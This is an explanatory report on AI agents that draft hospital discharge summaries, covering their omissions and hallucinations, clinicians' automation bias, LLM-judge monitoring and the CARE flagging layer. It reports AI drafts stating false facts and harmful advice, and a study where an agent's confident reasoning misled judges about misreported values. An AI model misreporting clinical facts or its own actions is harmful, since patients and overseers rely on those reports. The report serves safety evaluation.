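Reid's GP now reads that she takes apixaban, and she has a box of it at home. If she starts taking it again the next day, the ulcer may bleed. The same missing fact can also cause the opposite harm. If the medicines list correctly leaves apixaban out and the GP follows it, Reid may go for months without protection against a stroke, because nothing in the summary tells him to restart the drug.

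A safe entry would be "Apixaban stopped on 4 March because of a bleeding ulcer. Restart on 19 March if no further bleeding." Neither this entry nor the notes name the person who should check whether the ulcer has bled again, so the hospital doctor has to choose someone and add the name.

Software could catch this omission without a language model. It could compare the medicines Reid took before admission with those on her discharge list and show the doctor every difference the draft doesn't explain. The check would depend on both lists being right, but it would make someone look at the apixaban.

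### Medicines, doubts and jobs for the GP

In Stanford's tests, one summary described a patient as starting the anticoagulant apixaban, when the patient had switched to it from another anticoagulant, fondaparinux. The current drug was correct, but the GP would not have learned that the patient had already been taking an anticoagulant, or why the doctors had changed it. If fondaparinux had failed to prevent a clot, the next doctor to choose a drug would need to know about the failure.

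A draft from the pilot contained a similar mistake, again recording real events but omitting whether and why they were related. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* describes a draft that recorded a patient's change from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment, and that the oral antibiotics were to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A GP could reasonably have mistaken them for the end of the treatment and stopped them too soon. A physician rated the draft as likely to cause moderate harm, although independent reviewers decided that it posed no risk.

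AI summaries can get medicines wrong even when the source record is well organised. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), 31 clinicians assessed the model's summaries of 30 finished discharge letters, which a doctor had adapted from real ones. The facts in these letters were already gathered and in order, yet the medicines section of the summaries scored lowest for content and contained the most hallucinations. The clinicians also agreed least about that section, so two people checking the same draft may disagree about what needs correcting.

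One wrong word in a summary can affect whether doctors consider replacing a patient's heart valve. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* gives the example of a summary that changed the grade of a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, from "moderate" to "severe". The paper calls the change a hallucination, but it would be an inaccuracy under the definitions of Williams and colleagues, because the correct grade was in the record.

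AI-drafted summaries can also get dates wrong. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons assessed summaries by a small language model. In 35 of their 150 assessments, they gave one of the two lowest marks for correctness. In 26 of those 35, the problem looked at first like a wrong count of days since the operation. A GP who used such a count to decide when to restart a drug could restart it on the wrong day.

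A discharge summary can omit a doctor's uncertainty even if every statement in it is true. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the Stanford team's analysis of what was missing from its drafts. Some lacked plans for stable long-term conditions, some mentioned a detail without enough emphasis, and others didn't convey that the diagnosis was uncertain or that doctors were considering several. Suppose a doctor writes "probably pneumonia, can't exclude a clot in the lung, scan if no better", and the summary shortens this to "treated for pneumonia". If the patient is still breathless a week later, the GP will lack the best reason to suspect a clot.

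The summary also has to hand over unfinished work. *Anonymized sample of a MedAgentBrief-generated summary*, published by the tool's Stanford developers, covers a man with bleeding in the gut, substance withdrawal and a chronic viral infection. Under outstanding issues, the agent listed pending laboratory results and the risk of complications as a malnourished patient starts to eat again. A hurried doctor could easily forget either of these. But the list doesn't name anyone to chase the results, and "continue close monitoring" doesn't specify who should monitor him or for how long. The original notes may not have settled this, and the anonymisation may have removed some details. If nobody has taken on a task, it would be safer for the draft to include "no one assigned" than to leave the name out, because each reader may assume that someone else is responsible.

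Tasks unrelated to the main illness are particularly easy to leave out of a discharge summary. One of the essential facts in the Stanford test was that a patient would return the following week to have a small skin cancer removed from the cheek. The notes from the stay may mention such a task in only one sentence. Tests still running are also easy to miss when no note mentions them, although the laboratory system can list them.

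Agents sometimes do better than the doctor at this task. April Liang, a Stanford physician who worked on the study, described a draft that highlighted a patient's anaemia. The anaemia wasn't central to the hospital stay, and she hadn't been fully aware of it, but the patient's regular doctors needed to know.

An AI agent sometimes fails to produce a draft. When Carenzo and colleagues developed an early version of the London system, the standard content filter blocked some prompts because it classed their language as violent, so the team replaced it with a custom one. Notes about an assault or self-harm seem most likely to trigger a standard filter. A missing draft is annoying but fairly safe, because the doctor can see that it is missing.

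A less visible risk is that the London team's software could lose information from very long records before the model wrote the summary. GPT-4 could take in 128,000 tokens at once, and the notes from some stays were longer. The software split these notes into five overlapping pieces and prompted the model to delete duplicated information without changing any other words. The model could also delete something that only looked like a duplicate, such as the second of two similar dose changes.

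### How complete are doctors' own summaries?

Doctors leave out the same kinds of information. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* describes more than fifteen years of research in which conventional reports were often incomplete or late, or lacked a usable plan.

The way hospitals organise the work makes this likely. Carenzo and colleagues watched resident doctors in London write summaries. The doctors searched admission notes, ward-round notes, specialists' reviews, operation notes and results. Often one doctor had to do all of this for a patient many people had treated. Liang estimates that a summary takes her 15 to 30 minutes.

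Physicians in the San Francisco study made nearly two errors per summary, and the later study from Imperial College London found a lower standard. In the London study, 12 doctors who routinely write discharge summaries would have approved 70% of clinicians' summaries with no more than minor changes. The other 30% needed larger changes, although the hospitals had presumably already sent them out.

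The follow-up plans were worse still. Yesil reports that reviewers gave the requested actions and plans a high score for potential harm in 51.5% of clinicians' summaries, compared with 26.8% of the AI drafts. Imperial also describes the AI drafts as having fewer potentially harmful gaps and mistakes, but it gives no harm scores, so the exact figures come only from Yesil's article.

Much less is known about how often doctors get medicines wrong in these summaries. The main comparisons with AI score whole texts, and their headline results don't separate a lost change of medicine from any other omission. *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* describes an audit in Salford, near Manchester, that came closer. Clinicians rated fields such as "Medication Changes" and "Actions for GP" in 1,876 summaries as poor, good or perfect. Each summary took an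 average of 8 minutes and 35 seconds to assess, or about 268 hours in total. Few hospitals can spare that much time, so most probably don't know their own error rate. Without that rate, a hospital can't tell whether an agent would leave out Reid's apixaban more or less often than a tired junior doctor.

### Ten weeks of live use at Stanford

The Stanford pilot took place from August to October 2025 on a 24-bed unit with 11 attending hospitalists, senior doctors who specialise in hospital patients. They discharged 384 patients and used the agent's text, with edits, in 219 of the final summaries (57%). They also gave feedback on 100 drafts.

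| Finding | Drafts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| At least one omission | 25 |
| At least one inaccuracy | 20 |
| At least one hallucination | 2 |
| No potential for harm if sent unedited | 88 |
| Potential for mild harm | 11 |
| Potential for moderate harm | 1 |

Physicians considered the harm unlikely in nine of the 11 mild cases. No physician reported potential for severe harm. (Stanford University's article gives 21 mild cases, but that would make the total 110 instead of 100.)

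These are good results for unedited text, but they probably overstate the agent's performance. The physicians gave feedback on 88 of the 219 drafts they used and on only 12 of the 165 they didn't. Doctors have little reason to fill in a form about a bad draft they've thrown away, so the sample contains disproportionately many drafts that were good enough to keep. The physicians were also working, and they could report only the omissions they noticed. In the earlier test, where reviewers looked for specific facts, GPT-4o missed about a third of them. The pilot used a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may explain part of the difference.

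The person judging the harm also knew the patient. A doctor who remembers that the antibiotics were preventive may see no harm in a sentence that leaves this out, but the GP doesn't have that memory. The patients were also less ill than those on many wards, and nobody graded the physicians' own summaries in the same way. The pilot therefore gives some reassurance about safety on this unit but can't show whether the agent wrote better summaries than the doctors.

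The physicians thought they were saving more than ten minutes per summary, but the EHR's logs showed smaller changes. Of the seven physicians with earlier data for comparison, five became faster, by 2.9 minutes at most, and two became slower, by up to 1.5 minutes. Most took about as long as before to complete the patient's chart after discharge, but one took 4.3 days longer.

Burnout improved on average. Ten physicians completed surveys before and after the pilot, and their mean score for work exhaustion fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4 (P = .03). TechTarget reports that two of the ten had higher scores afterwards and three reported a greater mental workload. The pilot had no comparison group, and ten people are too few to rule out other causes, such as a quieter month or the novelty of the tool.

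The researchers suggest that revising a draft feels easier than starting from a blank page, even when it takes almost as long. That would help a doctor with six discharges to finish. The researchers also raise the risk that this benefit could disappear if managers relied on doctors' impression of the time saved and gave them more patients.

### Five comparisons with doctors

Studies that compare AI summaries directly with doctors' summaries have reached quite different conclusions.

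| Place | Patients | Model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 100 stays of 3 to 6 days | GPT-4 | Similar overall quality, but more errors in the AI summaries |
| New York | 100 stays of 4 to 8 days | A tool inside the EHR | AI summaries more complete, but with more hallucinations |
| Groningen, Netherlands | 292 stays in 16 departments | GPT-4o, inside the EHR | Similar total scores, but less complete AI summaries |
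| London | 1,294 stays, median 3 days | GPT-4o mini | AI summaries better on every main measure |
| Stony Brook, New York State | 60 stays of 7 to 21 days | Not named in news reports | Reviewers preferred the AI summary in 95% of cases |

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, a San Francisco study, is now mainly of historical interest. Reviewers found GPT-4's summaries more concise than the physicians' but less comprehensive (3.72 against 4.13 out of 5), which fits the common early view that language models wrote well but left things out.

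The New York study, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), came closer to ordinary work. It gave resident doctors ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to edit each of two summaries, one by a physician and one by the model. Without knowing which was which, the residents changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physician's. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions and found the AI ones more complete but also more likely to contain confabulations (hallucinations), so some invented statements had evidently survived the editing. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* identifies the tool as part of Epic's electronic health record and reports concern that polished text discourages doctors from looking for mistakes.

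The Groningen study used a later version of the same kind of Epic tool, with GPT-4o. According to *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, both reviewers trusted the physicians' text in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%, and they never both rejected a physician's summary. The median total score was 14 out of 15 for each, but the physicians did better on completeness and the model did better on conciseness.

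In London, reviewers would have approved 92% of the AI drafts with no more than minor changes, 22 percentage points more than for the clinicians' summaries. The two sets of summaries covered different patients, but with this many stays, chance differences between the groups should matter little if the researchers divided the stays fairly.

The Stony Brook study had the most one-sided result. UA.News' *In 95% of cases, doctors chose AI-generated discharge summaries* reports that hospital doctors and primary care physicians rated the AI summaries higher for accuracy, completeness and readability, and found fewer missing details. HeadTopics' *AI Discharge Summaries Improve Accuracy And Clinician Satisfaction At Stony Brook* (2026) adds that the primary care physicians found the AI summaries more useful for organising follow-up. Both kinds of summary contained errors, and their potential for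 harm did not differ significantly. However, the study covered sixty stays, which is too few to rule out a difference in harm. If a dangerous error occurred in 2% of summaries, the study would probably contain only one or two.

### Why the results disagree

The difference between the two studies' results may come more from the doctors' summaries than from the models. Reviewers in Groningen trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries, while reviewers in London would have signed only 70% with minor changes. The models' figures were much closer, at 85.3% in Groningen and 92% in London. Trusting a summary isn't the same as being willing to sign it, so the percentages aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that the model did better than the doctors in London partly because the doctors' summaries there were weaker.

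The letters in the Groningen study may have been better than average. Only 300 of the 1,065 patients discharged in the study week had a finalised physician's letter, so the researchers had to use those. Doctors who finish their letters promptly may also write them more carefully. The researchers couldn't compare the included patients with the rest, so they can't say how much this affected the result.

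The length of the summaries also mattered. Those written by physicians in Groningen averaged 204 words and ranged from 40 to 966, while the model's averaged 124 and never exceeded 176. That is enough for an uncomplicated operation but not for three weeks of complications. Of the 20 AI summaries rated least complete, ten lacked part of the clinical course, nine the management plan and five information about medicines. Raising the length limit for longer stays might fix some of these omissions without a better model.

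Each system was also given only part of the patient's record. The Groningen tool received laboratory results, vital signs and scans only if someone had mentioned them in a note. Stanford's pilot used only physicians' notes. When Carenzo and colleagues developed their prompt, they removed some nursing notes and board-round entries because the resident doctors considered them less useful for a summary. This reduces clutter, but it can also remove information recorded nowhere else, such as a nurse's note that a patient has trouble swallowing tablets.

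Reviewers also need the full record to check a summary's accuracy. The Groningen reviewers found no hallucinations, but they didn't have the full record, so they could catch only statements that looked implausible or clashed with the other summary. They could easily have missed an invented cardiology appointment, which would look like a real one. The New York doctors had read the patients' records, though only for ten minutes, and found more confabulations in the AI summaries. The difference between the two studies therefore doesn't show that the newer model no longer produced confabulations. The Groningen researchers point out that GPs don't see the full record either. This makes their test a realistic measure of trust, though it remains a weak measure of accuracy.

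Stony Brook's result suggests that long stays favour the model over doctors, even though they give it more text to get wrong. Long stays are also hard for doctors to summarise, especially those who take over a patient shortly before discharge, and Liang found the drafts most helpful in this situation. Carenzo and colleagues found no clear link between length of stay and whether doctors would sign the draft, but they had only 48 assessments. None of the five studies compared short and long stays to test whether the model's summaries get worse faster than doctors' do as the notes accumulate.

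A stronger model doesn't guarantee a better result. London used GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of the model that fell behind on completeness in Groningen. London's developers had designed the prompt with clinicians, while Groningen used the supplier's single prompt for all 16 departments and couldn't alter it. The London team's earlier work shows how much designing the prompt with clinicians can matter. Resident doctors refused to sign 47% of the drafts from the first prompt and 18% from the second, though the drop was partly due to a new answer on the form, "yes, with minor changes". On nine new cases, they refused one draft, would have signed three as they stood and wanted minor changes to five.

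Most of these studies also graded text that no doctor had corrected, although hospitals generally require doctors to edit such drafts. Editing doesn't always improve a draft. In a Korean study reported in JUCM, an urgent-care journal, six emergency physicians worked on 50 cases. Notes they wrote with AI help scored 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.03 for notes they wrote alone and 4.34 for unedited AI drafts. The physicians may have cut details they thought unnecessary, or something the next doctor would have wanted. Retrospective scores for unedited drafts can therefore underestimate or overestimate the quality of the final document.

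### Which model the hospital is running

Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies, so the older error rates are probably too high for the best current systems. Nobody can infer the new rates from general improvements in AI, since a model may get better at mathematics or programming and still write "takes apixaban" because the admission note came first. Stony Brook researchers published *Towards Inpatient Discharge Summary Automation via Large Language Models*, a study of GPT-4o, before their study of long stays. Comparing the two wouldn't isolate the effect of any change of model if the patients and the way of preparing the notes had also changed.

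Hospitals also may not run the newest model. In Groningen, Epic chose and maintained the model, and the hospital couldn't replace it. The supplier kept the exact prompt secret. Doctors there now use the tool for drafts, which they must review and edit. If the supplier changed the model or the prompt, the 292 graded pairs would come from a system no longer in use.

Stanford has already faced this problem. Its doctors kept using MedAgentBrief for six months after the pilot, and the hospital switched it off in April 2026 before introducing a similar tool from its EHR supplier. The 88 drafts without potential for harm came from MedAgentBrief. The researchers now plan to build a system for evaluating suppliers' products. To be useful on the ward, it would have to run again whenever a product changes.

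## Checking the agent's work

Hospitals whose agents only write drafts rely on a clinician to correct each draft before signing it. The protection this gives depends on the kind of error and on how long the clinician is willing to look for it.

### Finding a wrong line and finding a missing one

Joan Reid is ready to go home, and her doctor opens a second draft of her discharge summary. This one records that the doctors stopped her apixaban, but it has three other faults.

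| Fault in the draft | What the doctor sees | What she must do to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination: "Cardiology clinic on 20 March", which nobody arranged | A sentence about something she doesn't remember | Search the bookings and referrals, and find nothing |
| Inaccuracy: "Restart apixaban in two months", where the note has "2/52" | A sentence that reads normally | Open the specialist's note |
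| Omission: a biopsy of the ulcer, with the result still to come | Nothing | Go back through the record, or check the list of outstanding tests |

The invented appointment is the easiest fault to spot, at least for someone who looked after Reid and can't remember any talk of cardiology. The second fault is harder to spot. British doctors write 2/52 for two weeks and 2/12 for two months, and the model has confused them. Two months is an ordinary interval, so nothing in the sentence looks wrong. The doctor would see the mistake within seconds of opening the right note, but she has no particular reason to open it.

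Nothing in the draft shows that the biopsy is missing. Unless the doctor remembers it or checks the list of outstanding tests, she can find the omission only by going back to the record and working out what the summary should include, which is most of the work of writing one.

### Automation bias

A reader who trusts the text too much can miss even a visible error. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among doctors who used decision-support software.

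*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of the problem, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

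Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed set. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

Those averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 23 points in the cases that contained them. The physicians were making diagnoses from written cases, a different task from correcting a draft about a patient on their ward. The error rate was also far higher than would be acceptable in a working product. Doctors would have fewer errors to miss in real drafts, but they would also have less reason to stay suspicious.

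Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

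People also defer more when an output is hard to verify, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports in its review of this research. This is a concern for Reid's summary, where the most dangerous faults take the longest to check. But doctors can check a model's work well under the right conditions. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a Google research system. Cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified the hallucinations, and the combination made fewer errors overall. They were working in their own field, on a task that required them to look for mistakes.

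A warning on the screen may also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group saw the model's benchmark accuracy, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval includes very small benefits, and a green light on a wrong recommendation could make the doctor less careful than no light.

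### What reviewers removed in a children's emergency department

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a trial that comes much closer than diagnosis trials can to showing which errors in a discharge document get past the person who signs it. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to receive either a conventional discharge document, which staff assembled from templates, or an AI-assisted one, which staff edited from a draft by an open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covers 117 of the children, 59 with conventional documents and 58 with AI-assisted ones.

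| Error in the AI draft | Errors found | Removed in review | Survivors if drafts contained 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | About 4 |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 | About 15 |

The same reviewers removed 82% of the unsupported additions but 27% of the wrongly expanded abbreviations from the same drafts. The counts are small, and several errors may have come from one draft, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. It probably arises because an unsupported addition describes something the doctor knows didn't happen, while a wrong expansion replaces a correct phrase and looks much like it.

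Review therefore changes the mix of errors as well as the number. A hospital that tested only the drafts would find wrong expansions and unsupported additions equally common, and might spend its effort on the additions. In the signed documents, wrong expansions would outnumber unsupported additions by about four to one. This strengthens the case for keeping the original abbreviation beside each expansion, so that a wrong expansion such as "two months" appears next to the original "2/52".

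Assessors rated none of the discrepancies in the final records as seriously consequential. That is reassuring, but 58 AI-assisted records are too few to rule out rare serious errors. If one record in 20 contained a serious error, a sample of that size would still have about a 5% chance of containing none. The trial took place at a single centre and didn't follow the children's health afterwards. Families understood the two kinds of document about equally well.

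### Why counting edits says little about safety

The clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but 16 of the 22 wrong expansions would still have gone through. A manager who saw only the number of edited drafts on a dashboard might well overestimate how carefully the clinicians were reading.

Edit counts don't show how well doctors checked a draft, though they are popular because the EHR records them automatically. Suppose one doctor rewrites 30 words of Reid's summary because she dislikes the style, but leaves "two months" alone. A colleague who only changes "months" to "weeks" before signing has made far fewer edits, but may have prevented a stroke. A low count can mean that the drafts were good or that nobody read them.

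Yesil recommends comparing the unedited drafts with the final documents to see which errors persist. Somebody also has to check both against the patient's record, because comparing them won't reveal an omission that the doctor missed. The Salford auditors took about eight and a half minutes per summary. At that pace, 50 summaries would take about seven hours, and probably longer with the record to check, but a hospital could manage that every few months.

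### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, examined a tool at 16 outpatient clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe without being physicians, could press a button in the EHR to get feedback from GPT-4o on a patient's diagnosis, tests and treatment. They were free to ignore it. A panel of physicians then reviewed 1,469 of these encounters, comparing the notes before and after the advice.

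The panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%), with major safety concerns in 37 and minor ones in 78. The officers appeared to have carried the harmful advice into the final documentation in 67 of the 115 encounters, fully in 25 and partly in 42. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result.

In 118 encounters, the tool also reduced a risk already present in the officer's own notes. The abstract describes these risks as fully mitigated, but the results table counts full and partial mitigation together. Either way, the encounters where the tool helped outnumber those where harmful advice got through.

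Officers took up 58% of the harmful recommendations, whereas the 118 improvements amount to roughly a fifth of the 547 encounters in which the panel had safety concerns about the initial notes. Agweyu and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry in what clinicians adopt. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because removing a risk required a relevant suggestion, the officer's agreement and sometimes a drug or test that the clinic could provide. Some of the apparent adoption may also be coincidence. In 37 encounters the harmful output left out a critical alternative diagnosis, and an officer who hadn't thought of it either would have written a matching note without following the advice.

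Of the 50 encounters with hallucinations, 14 involved a misread drug name or a wrongly expanded abbreviation. The tool expanded "FGC", which the clinics use for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

Clinic visits are shorter and simpler than hospital stays, and the tool gave advice instead of writing the note. Its advisory role should have protected patients, because a harmful recommendation entered the record only if the Kenyan officer added it. When a ward doctor starts from a draft, any harmful recommendation in it stays unless the doctor removes it.

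### Minutes spent checking, minutes saved

If Reid's doctor did check every draft against the record, she would have to read all the notes from each hospital stay, which Lin and colleagues found contain about 580 sentences. At 15 words a sentence and 240 words a minute, that would take about 36 minutes, longer than the 15 to 30 minutes that Liang, the Stanford physician, takes to write a summary herself.

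A shorter check finds less. *CARE: A Conformal Safety Layer for Medical Summarization* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to the intensive-care test cases also called CARE) reports a small experiment in which three clinicians compared AI summaries with their sources, marked important omissions and then edited the text. Without software to help, they took 11.4 minutes per review on average and found 50.4% of the omissions. The sources were fairly short, either consultation transcripts or hospital records averaging about 115 sentences. The clinicians had never met the patients, so a ward doctor might work faster and remember more.

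The drafts save too little time to make up for such a check. The Stanford physicians saved at most 2.9 minutes per summary after whatever checking they did, or about 17 minutes for six discharges. A doctor who extended each check from five minutes to 11.4 would spend 38 more minutes on those six summaries, more than twice the time saved, and would still miss perhaps half of what the drafts left out.

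In practice, doctors check only some of the agent's work. The medicines and outstanding tests, which ordinary software can list, are a sensible place to start. For the rest, developers have tried to make checking less work or to have another model do part of it.

### Links to the source notes

The simplest aid is a citation, such as the source links in Scout and MedAgentBrief. With a link to the exact passage, Reid's doctor would see "2/52" next to "two months" and probably catch the mistake.

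Links still take time to follow. The multi-note discharge summaries that Bedi and colleagues tested averaged about 36 sentences. Checking one link per sentence, at ten seconds each, would take about six minutes, so most doctors will open only a few. A statement with a link also looks as though somebody has checked it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that explanations of an AI system's decisions don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Links to sources are better in that a reader can test them, but they could have the same effect on someone who never opens them. Links also lead only to sources for what the summary includes, so a doctor who opens every one still won't find an omission such as the missing biopsy.

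### Language models as judges

An LLM judge, a language model that checks or grades another model's output, can read the whole record every time and doesn't get tired. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used one. Where researchers had compared the judges with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong, but it varied substantially between tasks. The review also lists known biases. Judges may favour longer text, fluent but weak reasoning or the output of related models, and they can share the failings of the model they are checking.

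Earlier research by Fox and colleagues, cited in Ghafouri (2026), *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, found that judges of AI-written clinical notes could detect added or altered content but did little better than chance on omissions. A judge can check a statement in the draft by finding one supporting passage, but to find an omission it has to go through the source, decide which facts matter for this patient, and work out whether the draft contains each of them, perhaps in other words. Doctors themselves disagree about which facts matter.

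*Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from surgery. A patient who once received bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug, can suffer fatal lung damage years later from the high levels of oxygen that anaesthetists routinely use. The only mention of the drug may be one line in an old part of the record. Hospitals used to put a warning sticker on the front of the paper notes. Clegg and colleagues argue that, so far, the only way to check for omissions is to compare the output with the source by hand. They suggest using several automated measures together and calling in a person when the measures disagree, but nobody would be called in if every measure missed the bleomycin.

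### Planting errors to test the judges

A judge that flags everything will catch every error, so a detection rate alone doesn't show whether it can tell correct work from faulty work. Ghafouri's study, published in November 2026, addresses this by pairing correct runs with faulty copies. It starts with 193 correct runs of tasks in a simulated EHR, such as looking up a patient's potassium and ordering a replacement dose. AI agents produced most of the runs, and scripts produced the rest. Ghafouri then made 416 faulty copies, each with a single planted error, such as a tenfold overdose, the wrong patient or a skipped laboratory check.

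Six open-weight models judged the faulty and correct runs separately. The main measure is

discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged.

A judge that flags everything or flags nothing scores 0, and a perfect judge would score 1. The judges in the table below had instructions to examine each step.

| What the judge could read | Errors that left the final answer unchanged | Errors that changed the final answer | Correct runs flagged |
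|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the data the EHR returned | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

When the judges could read only the final answer, they flagged more than half of the correct runs and could not tell them from the faulty ones. Even a more capable judge could not have done better on errors that left the answer unchanged. If an agent orders potassium without first looking up the level, its answer may be word for word the same as that of an agent that looked it up, so a judge has no basis for telling the two apart. The same is true of Reid's missing biopsy, because a judge that reads only the draft can't check whether the record mentions one.

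EHR data made the largest difference to false alarms. Seeing the agent's reasoning did not help the judges overall, and it made misreported clinical values harder to detect, lowering the judges' discrimination by 0.18 in those cases. Perhaps the agent's confident account of a normal potassium distracted the judges from the abnormal figure in the data. A hospital that wants an independent check should probably show the judge the record without the agent's explanation.

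In this test, MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma model adapted for medicine, did worse than the general version of the same size and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. The grader supplied with the original tasks also wrongly accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check.

Together, the judges and a checker that applied fixed rules to the full record detected 97% of the planted errors. The rate would probably be lower for real agents' errors. The checker tests for the right patient, the required laboratory checks and the correct dose, and Ghafouri created the planted errors by altering much the same things. Real agents will fail in ways that nobody wrote a rule for. No clinician reviewed the harm ratings, and only 12 of the errors were in the worst category.

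Even a false-alarm rate of 7% can produce a lot of work. If 20 of 1,000 runs were faulty and the judge caught 18 of them, it would also flag about 69 correct runs. Staff would start to ignore the flags, much as they ignore deterioration alerts.

### What CARE guarantees

People usually set a judge's threshold by picking a score that seems reasonable, without knowing how many errors will go unflagged. CARE, built by Bedi and colleagues at Stanford and Google DeepMind, uses a sample of documents with known errors to choose a threshold that keeps the rate of unflagged errors below a set limit. The main tests used a limit of 15%.

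A strong model, GPT-5, first labels the errors in the sample. A cheaper one, GPT-5-mini, then scores each sentence five times, and the software averages the scores. In daily use only the cheaper model runs. CARE leaves the text unchanged and puts a red flag on summary sentences that the source may not support, and a blue flag on source sentences that seem important and missing from the summary.

For hallucinations, a summary counts as a failure if it contains even one unsupported sentence without a red flag. CARE picks the threshold with the fewest flags that satisfies

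(failures in the sample + 1) ÷ (documents in the sample + 1) ≤ 0.15.

The guarantee allows up to 51 failures in the sample of 350 documents. The chance of a failure in new documents of the same kind is then at most 15% on average. If a ward sends out 20 summaries in a week, up to three could be expected to contain an unflagged hallucination, and the guarantee would still hold.

The guarantee for omissions is weaker in one respect. It limits the average share of each record's omissions that go without a blue flag, again to 15%, with 95% confidence. If Reid's draft leaves out 20 relevant sentences and CARE flags 18, the missed share is 10%, which is within the limit, but the biopsy may be one of the two it missed. In the tests on long documents, CARE left at least one omission unflagged in 56 to 94% of cases, depending on the kind of document. The calculation also doesn't account for severity,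 so a forgotten anticoagulant counts the same as a forgotten vitamin.

A source sentence gets a blue flag only if it passes two thresholds, one for importance and one for absence from the summary. CARE has to set both together, because the average share of missed omissions rose to between 19 and 50% when the researchers set the first and then added the second. The software tries pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, from loosest to strictest, and stops at the first pair that fails a statistical test. From the pairs that passed, it chooses the one that gives clinicians the least to read. It needs at least 19 sample documents, because even a perfect result on 18 would not give 95% confidence.

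### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if the sample resembles the documents that come later. A hospital that calibrated CARE on short surgical stays couldn't rely on the guarantee for a complicated three-week stay on a medical ward. It would also have to recalibrate after a change of model, which is difficult where the supplier can change the model without involving the hospital, as in Groningen. Because the limit applies to the average over all patients, CARE could meet it and still do considerably worse for some groups, such as people with long records.

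The result also depends on what counts as an error. GPT-5 labelled source sentences as important partly on the basis of a human-written summary, so anything the summary's writer forgot was unlikely to count as an omission. Two clinicians independently labelled a small set of documents, and by their labels CARE flagged 88% of the hallucinated sentences. On the consultation transcripts, however, CARE missed 6.7% of omissions by one clinician's labels and 21.0%, which is over the limit, by the other's.

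The labelling model and the scoring model belong to the same family, so they may make the same mistakes. Bedi and colleagues simulated this by adding label errors that matched the scoring model's own. On discharge summaries, the failure rate for hallucinations rose to 27%. A hospital can avoid these shared mistakes by having clinicians label the sample, if it can spare them.

### How much is left to read

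The red flags are cheap to check, but the blue ones can cover most of the record.

| Kind of document | Summary sentences with a red flag | Source sentences with a blue flag |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 1 (24%) | 2 (26%) |
| Consultation transcripts | 4 (14%) | 15 (29%) |
| Hospital records for the account of a stay | 2 (14%) | 71 (62%) |
| Multi-note records for a discharge summary | 8 (23%) | 236 (66%) |

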